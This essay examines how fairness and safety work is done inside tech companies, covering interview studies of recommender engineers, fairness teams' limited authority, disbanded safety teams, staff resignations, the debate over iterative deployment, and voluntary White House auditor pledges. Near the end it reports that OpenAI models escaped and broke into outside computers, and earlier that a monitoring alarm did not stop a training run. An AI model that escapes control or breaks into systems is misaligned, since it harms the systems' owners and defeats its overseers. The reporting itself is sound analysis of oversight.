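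The engineers also had no agreed definition of fairness. A recommender system has to serve both the people who watch videos and the people who make them, and their interests can conflict. Suppose two groups of creators each make half of the videos on a platform, and 700 of 1,000 viewers prefer videos by group A. If each viewer is shown one video from the group they prefer, group A gets 700 views and group B gets 300. To give the groups equal views, the system must show 200 people a video they like less. The law settles only some of these questions. American law forbids racial discrimination in recommending job candidates, but not in recommending dates.

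Engineers therefore typically invented more than five new measures per project. Half of the engineers had trouble reusing older measures because nobody had written down what the code was for. Few had time to read academic research, and some were afraid to apply its methods to a live product. One said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

Another engineer mentioned having thousands of groups to compare. If an engineer checked 1,000 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would seem to be treated differently by chance alone, even if the system were perfectly fair. Checking each of these false alarms for ten minutes would take more than eight hours, or two weeks of the time available for fairness.

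Missing data makes the comparison even harder. For many groups, the engineers had too few examples to measure anything reliably. Legal staff also told them at the start of a project which sensitive characteristics they must not use to build the system. This rule can prevent direct discrimination, but a company without the data can't easily check for indirect discrimination. Twitter and Meta had to estimate race from other information.

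Engineers also can't run some tests until after release. A recommender system's results depend on how people react to its recommendations, and those reactions become new training data. Engineers could search old data for problems, but they often found more biases once people were using the system.

### What eleven interviews can establish

Small samples are good for finding common problems. If 20% of engineers at such companies had faced a certain obstacle, interviewing 11 of them at random would give a 91% chance of reaching at least one who had. If only 5% had faced it, the chance would be 43%, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that no one has the problem.

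Estimating how common a problem is requires more people. If 11 randomly chosen engineers all spend 10% of their time or less on fairness, one can be 95% confident only that at least 76% of their colleagues do too. Yan and colleagues' interviews justify less confidence than that, because they recruited through social media, direct emails and referrals rather than at random. People who care about fairness were probably more willing to talk, so the average engineer may spend even less time on it.

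The researchers also didn't interview the fairness teams, who might say that their advice was clear and that engineers ignored it. Some interviewees may have held back to protect company secrets or their own image. Most importantly, interviews can't establish that lack of time or unclear definitions caused any particular harmful release. For that, researchers would need to compare the number of failures at companies that had removed these obstacles with the number at companies that hadn't.

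The interviews also predate the rush to build chatbots. Emma Harvey, who worked on the recommender study, later co-wrote *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* (2025), based on interviews with 12 people who evaluate language models. Many couldn't use the published tests for stereotypes and demeaning output. Some tests didn't measure what they needed to know, and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using other, useful ones. So the problem of having to invent one's own measures has carried over to chatbots, though 12 interviews are too few to show how widely.

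### Advice, persuasion and vetoes

In most of the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, the fairness team gave advice that most engineers were free to reject. The team usually joined a project only after the model had gone into testing with real users, when changes were already hard to make. One engineer said that if the team wanted a single feature removed, "normally we will simply do it", but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Large faults are therefore more likely to be postponed than small ones.

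Engineers also complained that fairness staff sometimes commented on outdated designs, that those trained in psychology or communication used unfamiliar terms, and that some of the problems they raised had no known solution. An engineer given such a warning has no obvious next step, however serious the problem is.

The legal team, by contrast, took part from the beginning, gave clear rules and explained the risks behind them. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one engineer said. Engineers overwhelmingly liked working with the lawyers, and one wished that the fairness team had guidelines as clear. This good relationship may not be typical, because earlier studies often found friction between AI developers and lawyers who saw measurements of unfairness as a legal liability.

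Companies can also place people responsible for fairness inside the product team, where they know the current design and can raise a problem before the team has built much. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, who held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, found that some people took on this role informally. They organised meetings between departments and wrote teaching materials for colleagues. Because this work wasn't part of their official jobs, it often went unrecognised, and others came to expect too much of them. Making it an official duty would help, but people whose bonuses and promotions depend on the launch would still have a reason not to delay it.

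Giving reviewers the right to block launches stops more harmful releases, but also more good ones. Suppose a company plans 100 launches a year, five of them harmful, and its reviewers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. If every objection stops a launch, the company blocks four harmful launches and nine or ten good ones. If reviewers only advise, and product managers accept half of their objections at random, the company blocks two harmful launches and about five good ones. Managers who see many good launches delayed will probably want to weaken the veto. Better tests would help more than a change in authority, because reviewers would make fewer mistaken objections and miss fewer harmful launches.

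But better evidence doesn't help if managers can set it aside, and companies can also bypass reviewers who have formal authority. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 article in The Atlantic based on more than 90 interviews. It reports that OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that Sam Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols.

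OpenAI now has a board-level committee with final approval over safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at the company, joined it in September 2026, according to 新智元's Chinese article *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. The committee can refuse a launch, but it can't watch every training run. The same article describes a run in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but didn't shut it down. The run continued for two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand.

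Yan and colleagues recommend involving fairness teams earlier, documenting their measures and agreeing on a shared vocabulary. But they doubt that fairness can ever work entirely like a legal requirement, because a rule simple enough to give a yes or no may not suit every product. Meta's 10% limit on the imbalance in housing ads was possible because everyone had agreed what to count, whereas nobody has a comparable limit for how much a chatbot may flatter.

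### Teams that companies closed or moved

Even a well-placed team may not last. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its ethics team in late 2022, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team a year later. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer reported that the team had once had about 30 members, who helped designers apply the company's principles to products. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote the principles, and said it had been adding people to work on responsible AI. In early 2024, Google broke up a group that had reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles, and moved much of the work to its trust and safety department.

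OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024. In May it dissolved the Superalignment team, which was researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's two leaders had just resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). The team had been promised 20% of the company's computing power and reportedly never got it. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left to do research outside the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team working on that readiness.

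OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), the company confirmed in February 2026 that it had closed the team and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam left in July.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Its members may do more good inside product groups, where they can see new designs earlier. The Superalignment team also studied future systems rather than bias or flattery in ChatGPT, so its loss may have had little effect on the failures described here. But Ali and colleagues found that reorganisation itself did damage, because people who work by persuasion need to know whom to persuade. Reassigned staff may need months to build new relationships.

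These decisions would be easier to judge if companies reported how many people worked on safety before and after, how many launches those staff reviewed, and how many they delayed or stopped. Headcount alone would be of little use, because a large team that can only advise might prevent less harm than a small team that can block a launch.

### What objecting can cost

Three OpenAI safety researchers lost their jobs around the start of October 2026. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information, broken its policies and damaged trust. Achiam replied that researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information justified such a serious step. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article, quotes both statements. Without knowing what the three did, neither outsiders nor other employees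 can tell whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or punishing dissent, so employees may keep quiet to be safe.

Former employees have also had financial reasons to stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. It dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and Vox published the story.

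Staff who leave and speak openly often describe pressure rather than an order to ignore harm. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research in February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He gave no specific example. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI the same week, objected specifically to advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI had promised to label the ads and not let them influence answers, but Hitzig feared that the company's need for income would eventually weaken those promises.

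Resignation letters are a biased sample, since satisfied employees don't publish reasons for staying. Some readers have also suggested that people who resign on principle should disclose how much company stock they hold, because employees who have become rich take less financial risk by objecting. That may be true without making their objections wrong, but it suggests that colleagues who still need the salary are less likely to voice the same concerns.

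### The dispute over learning from release

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, which sets rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his essay.

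OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening its safeguards in response. Robinson accepts that the company has thrived this way, but he argues that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Repairs may not keep up, because if the number of failures halves each year but the average damage per failure triples, total harm still rises by 50% a year.

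In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he says they rush from one launch to the next and rarely have time to consider a major change. He also says he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to learn from those industries, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Before anyone builds much stronger models, he wants better methods for ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thinks the pressure must come from outside because staff are too busy to change course by themselves.

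OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or misuse a product. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example in which a limited number of employees used a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more insight into what the model was doing and more control over it.

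That is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But these failures appeared in internal use, without a public launch, so the example also supports more testing before release. If 5,000 employees each sent 20 messages a day, they would send 3 million in a month, and a fault that affects one message in a million would appear about three times. Employees still differ from the public, since few are young teenagers and probably few would confide a delusion to a product their employer can monitor.

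Releasing a product gradually can limit the harm a fault does while the company repairs it, but may not limit the harm done before the company recognises the problem. Suppose a fault would harm 1,000 people a day if everyone had the new version, 1% of those harmed complain, and the company needs ten complaints to recognise the problem. About 1,000 people will be harmed before it does, however many have the new version. If the repair then takes four days, a full release harms 4,000 more people, while a release to 5% of users harms 200 more.

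| Release | Time to notice | Harmed before the company notices | Harmed during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1 day | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% of users first | 20 days | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

A thousand cases of bad cooking advice may be acceptable if they reveal a fault that nobody foresaw, but even a few cases of a product encouraging suicide are too many. Robinson's argument is therefore strongest for severe and irreversible harm, and he has in mind AI agents that break into other computer systems. The argument is weaker for products like photo search, where a company can usually withdraw a feature and apologise.

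It also matters whether the company could have found the fault before release. Hardly anyone could have guessed that people would ask Google how many rocks to eat. But OpenAI could have tested its flattering update of April 2025 for sycophancy, because Anthropic had published a test for it more than two years earlier.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," the spokesperson added. The pause on the long-running model supports this, as does the company's decision to slow work on its most advanced models in August 2026, described in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026). But by then, OpenAI's models had escaped and broken into outside computers. The company does stop when it recognises a danger, but in that case it recognised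 the danger too late to prevent harm.

### Requirements from outside

Laws and settlements can give safety staff an argument that doesn't depend on how persuasive they are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks every year, including illegal content and harm to people's rights, so engineers can't treat this work as optional. But the engineers who spoke to Yan and colleagues said they lacked tools and standard procedures even when the law gave them a clear goal. Where no law requires companies to measure discrimination, they may avoid doing so because written evidence of it could be used against them in court.

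On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had each agreed, without a law requiring it, to set up an in-house safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the statement. SpaceX now owns xAI and X, so the pledge covers the owners of Google Photos, Facebook, Grok and ChatGPT.

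The companies must also publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should "aim" to meet by that date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

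An outside auditor could help with several problems that staff describe. Auditors don't depend on the product team for promotion, and managers may find a written report harder to ignore than a colleague's unease. But the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, and under the announced commitments neither the auditors nor the internal teams have the right to stop a launch. Meta's housing settlement was stricter because it set numerical limits and carried the threat of court action.

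The pledge also concerns different dangers from most of those described here. The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could do both without checking whether its image generator stereotypes women or its filters delete Black users' posts about racism. Whether the auditors check for these problems will depend on what the companies hire them to examine.
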